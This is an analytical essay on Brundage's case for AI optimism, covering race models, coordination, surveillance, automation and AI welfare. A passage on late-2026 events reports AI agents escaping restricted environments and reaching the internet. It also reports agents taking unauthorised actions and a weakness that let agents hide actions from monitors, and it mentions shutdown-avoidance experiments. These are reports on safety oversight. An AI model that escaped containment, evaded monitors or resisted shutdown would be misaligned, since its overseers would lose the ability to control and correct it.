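Whether AI is a good bet also depends on how bad failure would be. If success has a 10% chance and is worth 100, and failure is worth −20, the expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (−20) = −8. With a 50% chance of success, it would be +40, and the bet breaks even at a chance of one in six. Conditional optimism is true in all of these cases.

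A long list of conditions also makes success less likely than it may seem. If there are five conditions and people have an independent 80% chance of meeting each, they have only a 33% chance of meeting them all.

Solving every problem with AI would only remove the harm, and a harmless AI could still be nearly useless. Brundage's claim that things would then go well is therefore not trivial. He needs separate reasons to think AI would do great good, and he spends most of the essay on them.

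### Why he expects large effects

Brundage thinks AI matters mainly because it combines intelligence with the advantages of software. People can copy a computer program cheaply and run it faster on better machines, but until recently only humans and animals could do work that takes intelligence. A hospital that trains a good radiologist has one more radiologist, while a company whose program reads scans equally well can run 10,000 copies of it if it can pay for the computers.

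He adds, following Bostrom, that people can in principle give a powerful AI almost any goal. Brundage counts this idea, the orthogonality thesis, as a source of opportunity as well as risk. He also expects AI to outperform humans, as it already did at some narrow tasks in 2018 and might eventually do in general. People could then direct huge numbers of fast, capable systems at nearly any purpose.

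The same properties also make AI dangerous. A program that can search quickly for new medicines may also be able to search for poisons, and a thief can copy it as easily as its owner can. People therefore can't make AI safe just by leaving out the dangerous part.

### The conditions

Brundage considers solving the control problem, his name for alignment, perhaps the most important condition. People must learn to build AI systems that do no damage while learning, understand their instructions and accept human control. In 2018 he thought it unlikely that some of the more extreme worries, such as a system that could avoid being switched off, would come true with the AI of the time. The shutdown experiments of 2025 have made that view look dated, though he always regarded a solution to the control problem as essential in the long run.

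People must also prevent malicious use, the subject of his 2018 report, and unintended harm such as biased algorithms. An employer might train a hiring program on its own past decisions and so reproduce an old prejudice. Solving the control problem would not prevent this, because the program might be doing exactly what its owner asked.

Another condition is that no person or group gains undue power and wealth. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate, and machines that replaced them would remove that check. Brundage cites an early version of *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020), in which Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how a world with superintelligence would differ from the one policymakers are used to, and which considerations should therefore get extra weight. Finally, developers must avoid races in which they neglect safety to get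 ahead.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. If so, Brundage's control condition is easier to meet than he thought. But the essay rejects both utopian and dystopian visions of AI, so a reader who accepts it should also expect smaller benefits if AI goes well.

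### How a race makes developers careless

Brundage cites *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) on the danger of races. The paper, first published as a technical report, presents a mathematical model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
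3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e.

The number e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which matters a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but little if they range from 0 to 10.

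Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either team is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54.

The other team has the same temptation, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where each expects 0.25. A team that cut further, to 0.4, would expect only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, so neither gains by changing course alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and both teams are worse off than if they had both stayed careful.

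To find the general result, consider a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival. On the other side, it adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en)

and if μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. More enmity and more teams both reduce safety. With five teams instead of two in the example, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

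Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that knowledge can increase the chance of disaster. The table gives this chance, calculated from their formulas with μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

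A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose its lead is 0.3, e is 1, and it chooses a safety of 0.5. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, which gives it nearly a 20% chance of success instead of a worthless second place. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.3.

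The findings have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams makes the race safer. With μ = 10 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Where skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

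These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model gives every firm the same payoff of zero after a disaster. A firm that expected others to bear most of the damage would take more risks than the model predicts.

Readers in the online discussion *AI arms race* raised doubts that mostly suggest the model overstates the danger. They noted that an AI may have to be fairly safe to be of any use, and that the model has no government regulator. If the law required a safety of at least 0.8 in the two-team example, both teams would choose exactly 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to 20%. Each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.4, so the teams themselves would have a reason to want the law.

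Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging teams. But merging teams would concentrate power, which Brundage also wants to avoid. His conditions can conflict, so even someone who thinks each is achievable separately may doubt that people can meet them all at once.

The model also has teams choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers have to keep advancing safety research as their systems improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a different simple model, in which an AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range that developers know how to handle. Research extends that range, and developers sometimes have to hold back until it does. Racing makes them less willing to hold back and leaves less time for research at each level of capability.

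*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. This is in some tension with the finding that a race is safer when rivals know less about each other. Armstrong and his co-authors anticipated this problem, noting that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements depend on. The 2026 paper also warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they considered falling behind a rival unacceptable.

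### Assuming the problems solved

Brundage lists these difficulties in a single paragraph, then assumes for the rest of the essay that people have solved them all, so that he can focus on the benefits.

His defence is that hardly anyone had analysed the benefits carefully. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests why people in AI safety neglected them. Some expected extinction and concentrated on preventing it, while those who worked on policy avoided anything like science fiction for fear of looking odd. Recent progress had also drawn attention to practical machine learning research. These reasons concern people's careers and priorities, and don't show that the benefits were unimportant or already well understood.

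Researchers also commonly assume that one problem is solved so they can study another. An engineer can work out how much traffic a bridge would carry before anyone knows whether the riverbed will support it. If the bridge would carry very little, nobody needs to survey the riverbed. Brundage's essay could be used the same way. If even a perfectly controlled AI would do people little good, there would be much less reason to risk building one.

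But the people who most need convincing, including Häggström, already agree that success would be wonderful. They doubt that people will achieve it, and Brundage gives them little reason to think otherwise. He says that there is no contradiction in a highly intelligent system that works for human welfare without resisting or resenting its position, that many researchers are trying to build one, and that he knows of no reason why the political difficulties should be insurmountable. These points support the claim that success is possible, but they are consistent with a chance as low as 1%.

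Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He is frustrated that Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and the claim that all will be well if everyone does their job, a claim he thinks Amodei asserts more than argues. The complaint is less fair to Brundage, who says plainly that he is making an assumption.

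Solving the problems may also reduce the benefits. To stop terrorists from designing a virus with AI, for instance, a company may have to restrict the model that biologists would use to design vaccines. To keep control of AI, people may have to avoid building the most capable systems. Brundage describes what AI could do if the problems were solved without limiting its capabilities, so his picture is closer to an upper limit than to what a careful society would get.

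### Whether people need AI to prosper

Brundage also makes the stronger claim that AI is necessary for each of the three benefits he describes (faster work, better cooperation and a society of leisure). He is responding to people who think AI is too risky for anyone to develop, and he calls it an essential pillar of long-run human prosperity.

The claim is hard to defend in full. Without advanced AI, people eradicated smallpox and agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Brundage grants that humans would make some of the scientific advances he has in mind without it, but more slowly. He also accepts that a society could reach a life of leisure by political means without advanced AI, although with a lower standard of living. He therefore defends a narrower claim, that people need AI to reach the highest levels of prosperity, or to reach them soon.

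Even the narrower claim is a good argument against giving up AI forever, because we would then never reach those levels. It is a much weaker argument against waiting. Suppose success would bring one unit of benefit a year until a date 1,000 years from now, and failure would bring nothing. Going ahead today with a 60% chance of success has an expected benefit of 600 units. Waiting 20 years to raise the chance to 65% has an expected benefit of 0.65 × 980, or 637. The people who would die during those 20 years have a reason to object, but the example shows that we need not rush AI to get benefits that depend on it.

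Brundage also concedes that AI could turn out very badly. Humans might not survive, although he points out that they have been able to destroy themselves without AI since the invention of nuclear weapons. Someone might use AI to set up a worldwide authoritarian state that nobody could overthrow. Countries might fight over the larger share of AI's benefits and overlook how much they could all gain.

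He also imagines people adopting an AI system that at first seems to reflect their values but eventually leads to cultural stagnation and human weakness. The system would have passed every test at the start. People might simply stop learning to do things that machines did better, and a few generations later be unable to judge whether the machines were serving them well. People would therefore have to keep checking Brundage's conditions long after they believed they had met them.

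### The conditions in late 2026

OpenAI paused training its most advanced systems twice in the second half of 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some of this work and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Its largest training run stayed on hold. Altman attributed the decision to several research findings that showed varying degrees of misalignment (杨, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, "OpenAI continues its pause in frontier model training").

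According to the same article, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the company already had tools for detecting what a model was trying to do, but had not applied them to the test that led to the attack because it had underestimated the model. Brundage described the control problem as something people must learn to solve, and in this case OpenAI had learned part of the solution but did not use it.

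OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, and it resumed training on 1 October.

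According to The Tribune, OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' activity more broadly since the attack on Hugging Face, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. Unauthorised actions by agents are an everyday form of the control problem.

Monitoring is now central to the discussion. A model can be monitored if people, or other AI systems working for them, can see and understand what it is doing. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research disclosed that agents at OpenAI could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all such weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the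 fixes.

Amodei had called on the industry in September to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Altman agreed within hours and Elon Musk also supported the call, while Donald Trump was sceptical. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement among the major companies but noted that other forces were still pushing them to speed up. Anthropic itself was speeding up. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) and other reports, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work.

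On 30 November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also said that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes six weeks a substantial delay.

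This is close to the case in the race model where everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's level of safety depends on the size of its lead. Under the model, companies a few months apart would be expected to take very little care. They have been somewhat more cautious than that, perhaps because an accident would also drive away customers and bring in regulators. But the pauses were short, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, which will make up some of the lost time.

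Amodei wants American law to require much more. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists his proposals, which include risk assessments before each new training run, mandatory outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. He would also let regulators block the training of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

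He suggests slowing the use of AI to build better AI by initially requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait.

OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They would raise the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the models. Brundage counted performance beyond the human level among the sources of AI's benefits, so limiting it would mean giving up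 some of those benefits to keep control.

Such thresholds need a measure that companies can share, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave each of those words a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. One that gave each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2, which is better. But a model can predict text well without being safe, and Pachocki concedes that companies calculate perplexity differently.

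OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on this measure. In the race model, telling rivals about one's capability usually makes the race more dangerous. But rivals in the model cannot make agreements, and real companies could hardly keep to a limit without knowing whether the others did. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

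The companies have given less attention to some of Brundage's other conditions. The compulsory tests that Amodei proposes would focus on biological and cyber threats, loss of control and national security, so they would cover the worst malicious uses but not biased algorithms. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman did warn in September about power concentrating in one person or company. He and Brockman rely on competition to prevent this, although competition also drives the race.

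Critics suspect that the proposals themselves would concentrate power. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same overview, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas this debate is public. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down, but his company sells the chips used in the AI race.

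OpenAI has not explained what role governments should play or what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. Amodei would leave enforcement to the law. This would also help because a court might treat an agreement to slow down, made only among competitors, as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be allowed.

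## Brundage's three reasons for optimism

Brundage assumes the conditions are met and describes three benefits of advanced AI. It could speed up work of nearly every kind, help people and governments keep their agreements, and let everyone live well without having to work. AI already speeds up some work, but freeing everyone from work would require machines that can do every human job.

### Task expedition

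In his essay in Bentley and colleagues, Brundage calls the faster completion of tasks *task expedition*. This includes work that people could finish with enough time and money, and work they could never finish because human memory is limited and large groups are hard to organise. AI can help even when it performs worse than a human, as when a mediocre program sorts ten thousand photographs overnight and saves someone a week of dull work.

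Brundage expects the most radical effects in science and engineering. One computing unit can perform billions of operations a second, compared with hundreds for its counterpart in the brain, and people can keep adding hardware. The speed ratio of roughly ten million to one doesn't mean a computer could think ten million times faster, because the brain has about 86 billion neurons working at once and nobody knows how many operations a thought takes.

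Brundage thinks the only clear limits on what very advanced AI could achieve are the laws of physics. Those laws allow much faster computers, stronger materials and cheaper energy, partly through manufacturing that places individual atoms. He even doubts that ageing is a permanent part of human life.

But physics tells us only how far progress could go, and other things may decide how fast. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

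1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with two years of design and analysis and eight of laboratory work and trials. If AI does the design and analysis a thousand times faster, the drug still takes eight years and about 18 hours, so the whole project is only 1.25 times faster. Robots could run more experiments at once, and simulations might replace some of them, but a trial to test whether a drug protects people for five years ordinarily has to last at least that long.

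People can also be slow to use what they already know how to make. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that researchers had proved the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the first COVID-19 vaccines to use it did not arrive until late 2020.

Mistakes also take time to fix. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that the consequences of errors explain much of where AI agents do and don't work well. He finds tools that research and write reports more useful than an agent that shops online. A reader can discard a bad paragraph, but a bad purchase costs money. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, while an AI does it in one minute and a person checks the result in 20, saving 39 minutes. If one in ten results still contains a mistake that takes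 ten hours to fix, fixing mistakes takes an average of one hour per task, which is more than the time the AI saves.

Danaher's interview with Brundage for Philosophical Disquisitions also covers a worry about "speed mismatches", which arise when AI speeds up one activity but not another that has to keep pace with it. A paper on international security from OpenAI gives the example of submarines with nuclear missiles, which deter an attack only while the enemy cannot find them. If AI made progress in detecting objects under the sea ten times faster from 2030, researchers would have made a century's progress at the old rate by 2040. The US Navy would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, but detection would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life.

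Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns more generally that AI could bring great challenges much faster than human institutions can normally handle them, leaving no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Well-aligned superintelligence might solve some of these problems, but others would arrive before the superintelligence does. Faster work is therefore not always a benefit, even if every machine does exactly what its owner wants.

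### Mathematics and software

Mathematics should suit task expedition well, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check some of the results. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean.

Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, but this is much less work than checking a long argument by hand. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose, however, and a specialist has to check those.

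Checking could itself create a speed mismatch. Suppose an AI wrote 700 papers in a month and half of them lacked a Lean proof. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each of those, checking them all would take 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Even so, if a modest share of the papers were correct and interesting, they would be better evidence for Brundage's optimism than anything he could cite in 2018.

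In software, activity could grow faster than results. For example, if developers using AI wrote three times as much code but released only one and a half times as many programs, they would be writing twice as much code for each release.

This could happen because developers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Some of the extra code might still improve existing programs or be used inside companies, where a count of releases would miss it. But nobody could work out how much people had gained just by measuring how much faster the AI wrote code.

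The benefits of a new technology can also come late. American factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine.

### Agreements and the prisoner's dilemma

Brundage's next benefit is better coordination. Many conflicts persist because each side would gain by cheating on an agreement that would leave both better off. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries can each keep or break a treaty limiting a dangerous weapon. The first country's payoffs are as follows.

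| First country | Second country keeps the treaty | Second country breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the treaty | 3 | 0 |
| Breaks it | 5 | 1 |

The second country faces the same payoffs. Whatever its rival does, each country gains by breaking the treaty, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

Brundage says that people have long used such dilemmas to justify strong governments and international institutions, but that these have two weaknesses. It is hard to see whether people are keeping an agreement, and hard to trust people whose intentions nobody can observe. He thinks AI could help with both.

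Suppose inspectors detect a breach with probability p and the guilty country then pays a penalty F. A country that breaks the treaty while its rival keeps it now expects 5 − pF, and by keeping the treaty it would get 3. Neither country gains by being the first to cheat if

pF > 2

With a detection probability of 25%, the penalty must exceed 8. If AI raises that probability to 80%, a penalty above 2.5 is enough. Better monitoring can therefore make a treaty work even when countries would never accept very harsh penalties.

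False accusations make this harder, so a monitoring system that merely raises more alarms could make agreement impossible. If inspectors wrongly punish a compliant country with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q)F > 2. Suppose p is 50% and q is 30%. The penalty must then exceed 10, and a compliant country would expect less than 3 − 0.3 × 10 = 0, which is worse than the 1 it gets with no treaty. If p is 90% and q is 10%, a penalty just above 2.5 is enough, and a compliant country would expect nearly 2.75.

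Brundage applies the idea to the spread of nuclear weapons and mentions the disputes over Iran and North Korea. Governments monitor online and physical activity imperfectly, so people can still sell nuclear secrets. AI could collect and analyse information from many more sources, and small, cheap drones could watch more places. He also has in mind arms control, environmental repair and cybercrime.

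Iran fits his argument better than North Korea does. Inspectors have spent years trying to establish what Iran was doing, whereas seismometers around the world detected North Korea's nuclear tests. Other governments knew North Korea was in breach but could not impose a penalty large enough to stop it. AI surveillance raises the chance of detection (p in the formula), but governments still have to impose the penalty (F).

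### Watching without watchers

Monitoring agreements on this scale requires collecting a great deal of information about people. Brundage acknowledges that governments have abused surveillance and does not want to make light of it, but he suggests that AI could reduce the abuse by replacing some of the people involved. For example, an employee of the US National Security Agency may be tempted to misuse private data for personal reasons. Auditors could check an AI system's code to make sure that nobody sees data without permission, or that no human sees it at all.

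He goes further with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it remains encrypted. In a very simple version, two hospitals want to know how many patients with a certain disease they have altogether, but neither will reveal its own number. The first has 12, adds a secret number, 50, and sends 62. The second has 7, adds 31 and sends 38. A computer adds these to get 100. Someone who knows only that the secret numbers total 81 subtracts that from 100 to get the correct total, 19, and the computer never receives either hospital's count.

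Real systems use much harder mathematics. They allow multiplication as well as addition, which is enough in principle to run any program on encrypted data, though far more slowly than usual. An AI could then search encrypted messages for signs of a crime without access to their contents.

The method protects data from whoever does the computing, but it doesn't stop a government from searching for the wrong things. A dictator could search encrypted messages for plans to protest as easily as for plans to build a bomb. Someone must also hold the key that decrypts the answer. An audit is less reassuring for a neural network than for ordinary software, because the network's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that an auditor can't interpret just by reading them.

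Rare crimes cause another problem. Suppose 100 people in a country of 100 million trade in nuclear secrets. A system that detects 99% of them and flags only one in 1,000 innocent people would flag 99 traders and about 100,000 innocent people. Unless the country punished everyone flagged without further evidence, human investigators would have to examine all of those people's private lives to find the guilty ones.

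Removing corruptible people also removes people who might object. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed the extent of its surveillance to journalists. Nobody could make a similar disclosure about a system that no human could look into.

The gain in coordination therefore has to be weighed against the danger of total government surveillance. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a narrow corridor between a despotic state and a weak one. AGI might push a society toward despotism by giving the state much greater powers of surveillance and control. It might also have the opposite effect, if private groups with AGI made the state look weak and illegitimate. Brundage's proposals would help guard against a weak state, but they could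 easily lead to despotism.

More limited kinds of monitoring look safer. 80,000 Hours recommends developing tools for "structured transparency", which would let countries detect specific threats, such as another country building dangerous weapons, with less loss of privacy than ordinary surveillance. It also wants AI systems that impartially check compliance with agreements, and others that search vast numbers of possible deals for one that suits both sides. It admits that such tools could help one group outmanoeuvre the rest or even seize power, but guesses that truly malicious actors are uncommon. This is only moderately reassuring, because a single dictator who succeeded would be enough to cause the harm. Giving many people and institutions access to the tools, as 80,000 Hours also suggests, is a better protection.

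AI development is now one of the areas that most needs such agreements. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Brundage warns that rapid development is driving companies to cut corners and could lead to catastrophic accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify an agreement on AI. The chips used to train large models would occasionally save a snapshot of the model. The developer would keep enough records to show inspectors how the training had produced each snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them. This would be much narrower surveillance than reading citizens' messages. But if improved methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips, inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller quantities,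 and p would fall.

### A society of leisure

The last benefit is a prosperous society in which nobody has to work. Brundage argues that machines could in principle do every human job, because human thought and behaviour are physical processes that other physical systems can eventually simulate. Computers would do the thinking and robots the physical work. He takes no position on when this will happen, but thinks it probably will some day. Like Häggström, he assumes that the mind is physical, but his argument depends only on machines matching people rather than surpassing them.

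A machine that can do a job will not necessarily replace the person doing it, because the machine may cost more or customers may prefer a human. But if a company could run an accounting program as good as a human accountant for 50 cents an hour, few people could live on the wage it would pay a human accountant. Brundage says people would then have to renegotiate the social contract.

Brundage describes several possible results. Governments might pay everyone a basic income. Citizens might decide that needing to work is good for people and ban the automation of certain jobs. Some paid work might survive because customers value having a person do it. Or people might not have to work, and could spend their time on activities worthwhile in themselves, such as making art, learning, playing games, bringing up children or being with friends. He argues that this leisure society could be very valuable,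 but does not claim that it is the best or most likely outcome.

Brundage's estimate of the benefits is bold. Once machines can do everything, he sees no clear physical reason why everyone could not live at least as well as anyone ever has. Where material goods are not enough, he suggests immersive virtual reality and artificial companions. This overlooks that some good lives depend on things not everyone can have. A surgeon may value being the person who can save a patient, and machines that perform every operation would take that away. She could save simulated patients in virtual reality, but she might reasonably think it was not the same.

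In *Economic Possibilities for Our Children*, Brundage (2015) recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast economic growth impressively well in 1930 but wrongly expected working hours to fall greatly. He cites Robert and Edward Skidelsky's explanation that people enjoy some kinds of work, face social and economic pressure to work, and always want more. Full automation would be different because employers would have no reason to offer jobs, even if people still wanted them.

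Losing a job usually makes people unhappy, but this doesn't settle whether a leisure society would be good. Surveys usually find retired people more satisfied with life than unemployed people, although neither group works. Retired people have an income and don't feel that they have failed. The 2015 paper also mentions the philosopher Luciano Floridi's political worry that people without work might become lazy and ignorant voters, content with entertainment. Brundage admitted then that he had not addressed it.

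### Who would own the machines

The legal scholar Posner (2024) observes that the apocalyptic and utopian forecasts about work describe nearly the same future. In both, machines take most of the jobs and a few owners receive what the economy produces, but in the utopian version the state makes the owners share it.

The sharing looks affordable. Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a year and receive 60 as wages. Automation then triples production to 300 but eliminates wages, so five owners receive everything. A 20% tax on their income would replace all the lost wages and still leave the owners with far more than before. It would be harder for everyone else to get the owners to pay it.

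In an interview with Wilbin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compares people in this position to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had all the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He fears that AI able to do all human work would gradually disempower people, and that democracy may prove a brief episode in history. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work and taxes would also have less reason to keep them healthy and educated.

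Oil wealth suggests that institutions can make a difference. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it put much of the income into a public fund. In many other countries, rulers used oil money to stay in power without needing the public's consent. If people want to share the income from machines, they would be wise to arrange it while employers and governments still need them.

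Brundage imagines a minimum income for all members of society but does not say whether "society" means a country or the world. A basic income in Norway would not help someone in Bangladesh whose customers had switched to machines. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2020) discusses a deliberately provocative scenario in which a few countries profit from AI and look after their own citizens while others fall into extreme poverty.

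### Häggström on unemployment, and the evidence so far

Häggström imagines a similar life of art, culture and love, or of extremely enjoyable video games. He cites a McKinsey estimate of AI's enormous economic value, but warns against equating economic growth with better lives. He then asks how people could organise a society without work, and how they could get there from today's society without unprecedented inequality and unrest. Brundage gives several answers to the first question, but hardly discusses the transition.

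Häggström's example was driverless vehicles, which he thought might eliminate the jobs of millions of truck, bus and taxi drivers within perhaps 20 years. He acknowledged that earlier machines had also replaced workers, who had mostly found new kinds of work. But he thought this time was different because machines were taking over intellectual as well as manual work, and were doing it faster.

The speed of automation matters because the number of people between jobs depends on how many lose theirs each year and how long they take to find another. If automation displaces 2% of workers a year and they need six months to find a new job, about 1% are out of work because of it at any time. If it displaces 10% a year and they need two years, about 20% are. Rapid automation could therefore cause mass unemployment on the way to a leisure society, even if there were eventually enough new jobs for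 everyone.

So far there is little sign of mass unemployment, though young workers may be an exception. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

A decline that large fits the idea that AI is taking over the simple tasks through which beginners learn a profession. Employers may find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss experienced staff. But they also hire fewer beginners when borrowing is expensive or when they hired too many people a few years earlier, so AI may not have caused the whole decline. If AI caused much of it, companies may later run short of experienced workers.

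We can infer little from the calm in overall employment about what would happen once machines could do most jobs. Häggström's 20-year timeframe for drivers has more than ten years left. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, but humans still drive nearly all trucks and buses.

### The welfare of AI systems

A leisure society would depend on machines that worked constantly, so Brundage asks whether the machines could have welfare. He isn't sure the concept applies to them, but thinks the question deserves serious study. He is drawn to the principle that nobody should discriminate between minds merely because one runs on a brain and another on a chip. He adds that scientists may still discover that the material affects what kinds of consciousness are possible.

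Earlier societies gave some people leisure by enslaving others. Brundage thinks AI at least offers a chance of leisure for everyone without such a crime, and suggests designing systems that cannot suffer even if they are conscious. His suggestion is more permissive than Metzinger's proposed ban on research that risks creating conscious machines. It would be hard to carry out, because researchers do not agree on how to tell whether a machine is conscious, let alone whether it suffers.

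Building a machine to serve might wrong it even if it could not suffer. If someone bred a human who felt no pain and wanted only to serve, most people would still think the breeder had wronged him. Whether the same is true of a machine depends on whether it has interests besides avoiding suffering. If it does, those interests conflict with Brundage's requirement that AI systems accept human control.

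He also mentions that AI systems might one day enjoy more welfare than the humans they serve, individually and in total. He thinks the universe is large enough for both to flourish. Forethought is more concerned, and lists digital beings who deserve moral consideration among the challenges people should prepare for now.

### Settling space

Brundage ends by combining the three benefits. AI could speed up the development of technology for settling space, which would give people vast amounts of land and materials and new places to explore. He thinks this, together with cheaper goods and improved human minds, could lead to a new Renaissance. Better coordination would allow international and perhaps eventually interplanetary agreements against using AI as a weapon.

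Brundage's case for optimism depends on AI's benefits arriving in a suitable order. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever reaches space first will gain vast resources and can use them to extend their control. If AI provides fast spacecraft before reliable treaties, the first settlers could decide how those resources are divided.

Distance would also make the treaties harder to enforce. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four light-years away, so people on Earth would learn of a breach there more than four years later, and any penalty would take at least as long to arrive. People would do better to agree on the rules before anyone leaves.

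## How the arguments were shortened, and how readers took them

Häggström and Brundage each had seven or eight pages, including references, in the collection by Bentley and colleagues for arguments that fill whole books elsewhere. They were writing for MEPs and parliamentary staff, few of whom would have known the literature. Both had to leave out a great deal, and summaries of their essays omitted more.

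### Two ways of writing for lawmakers

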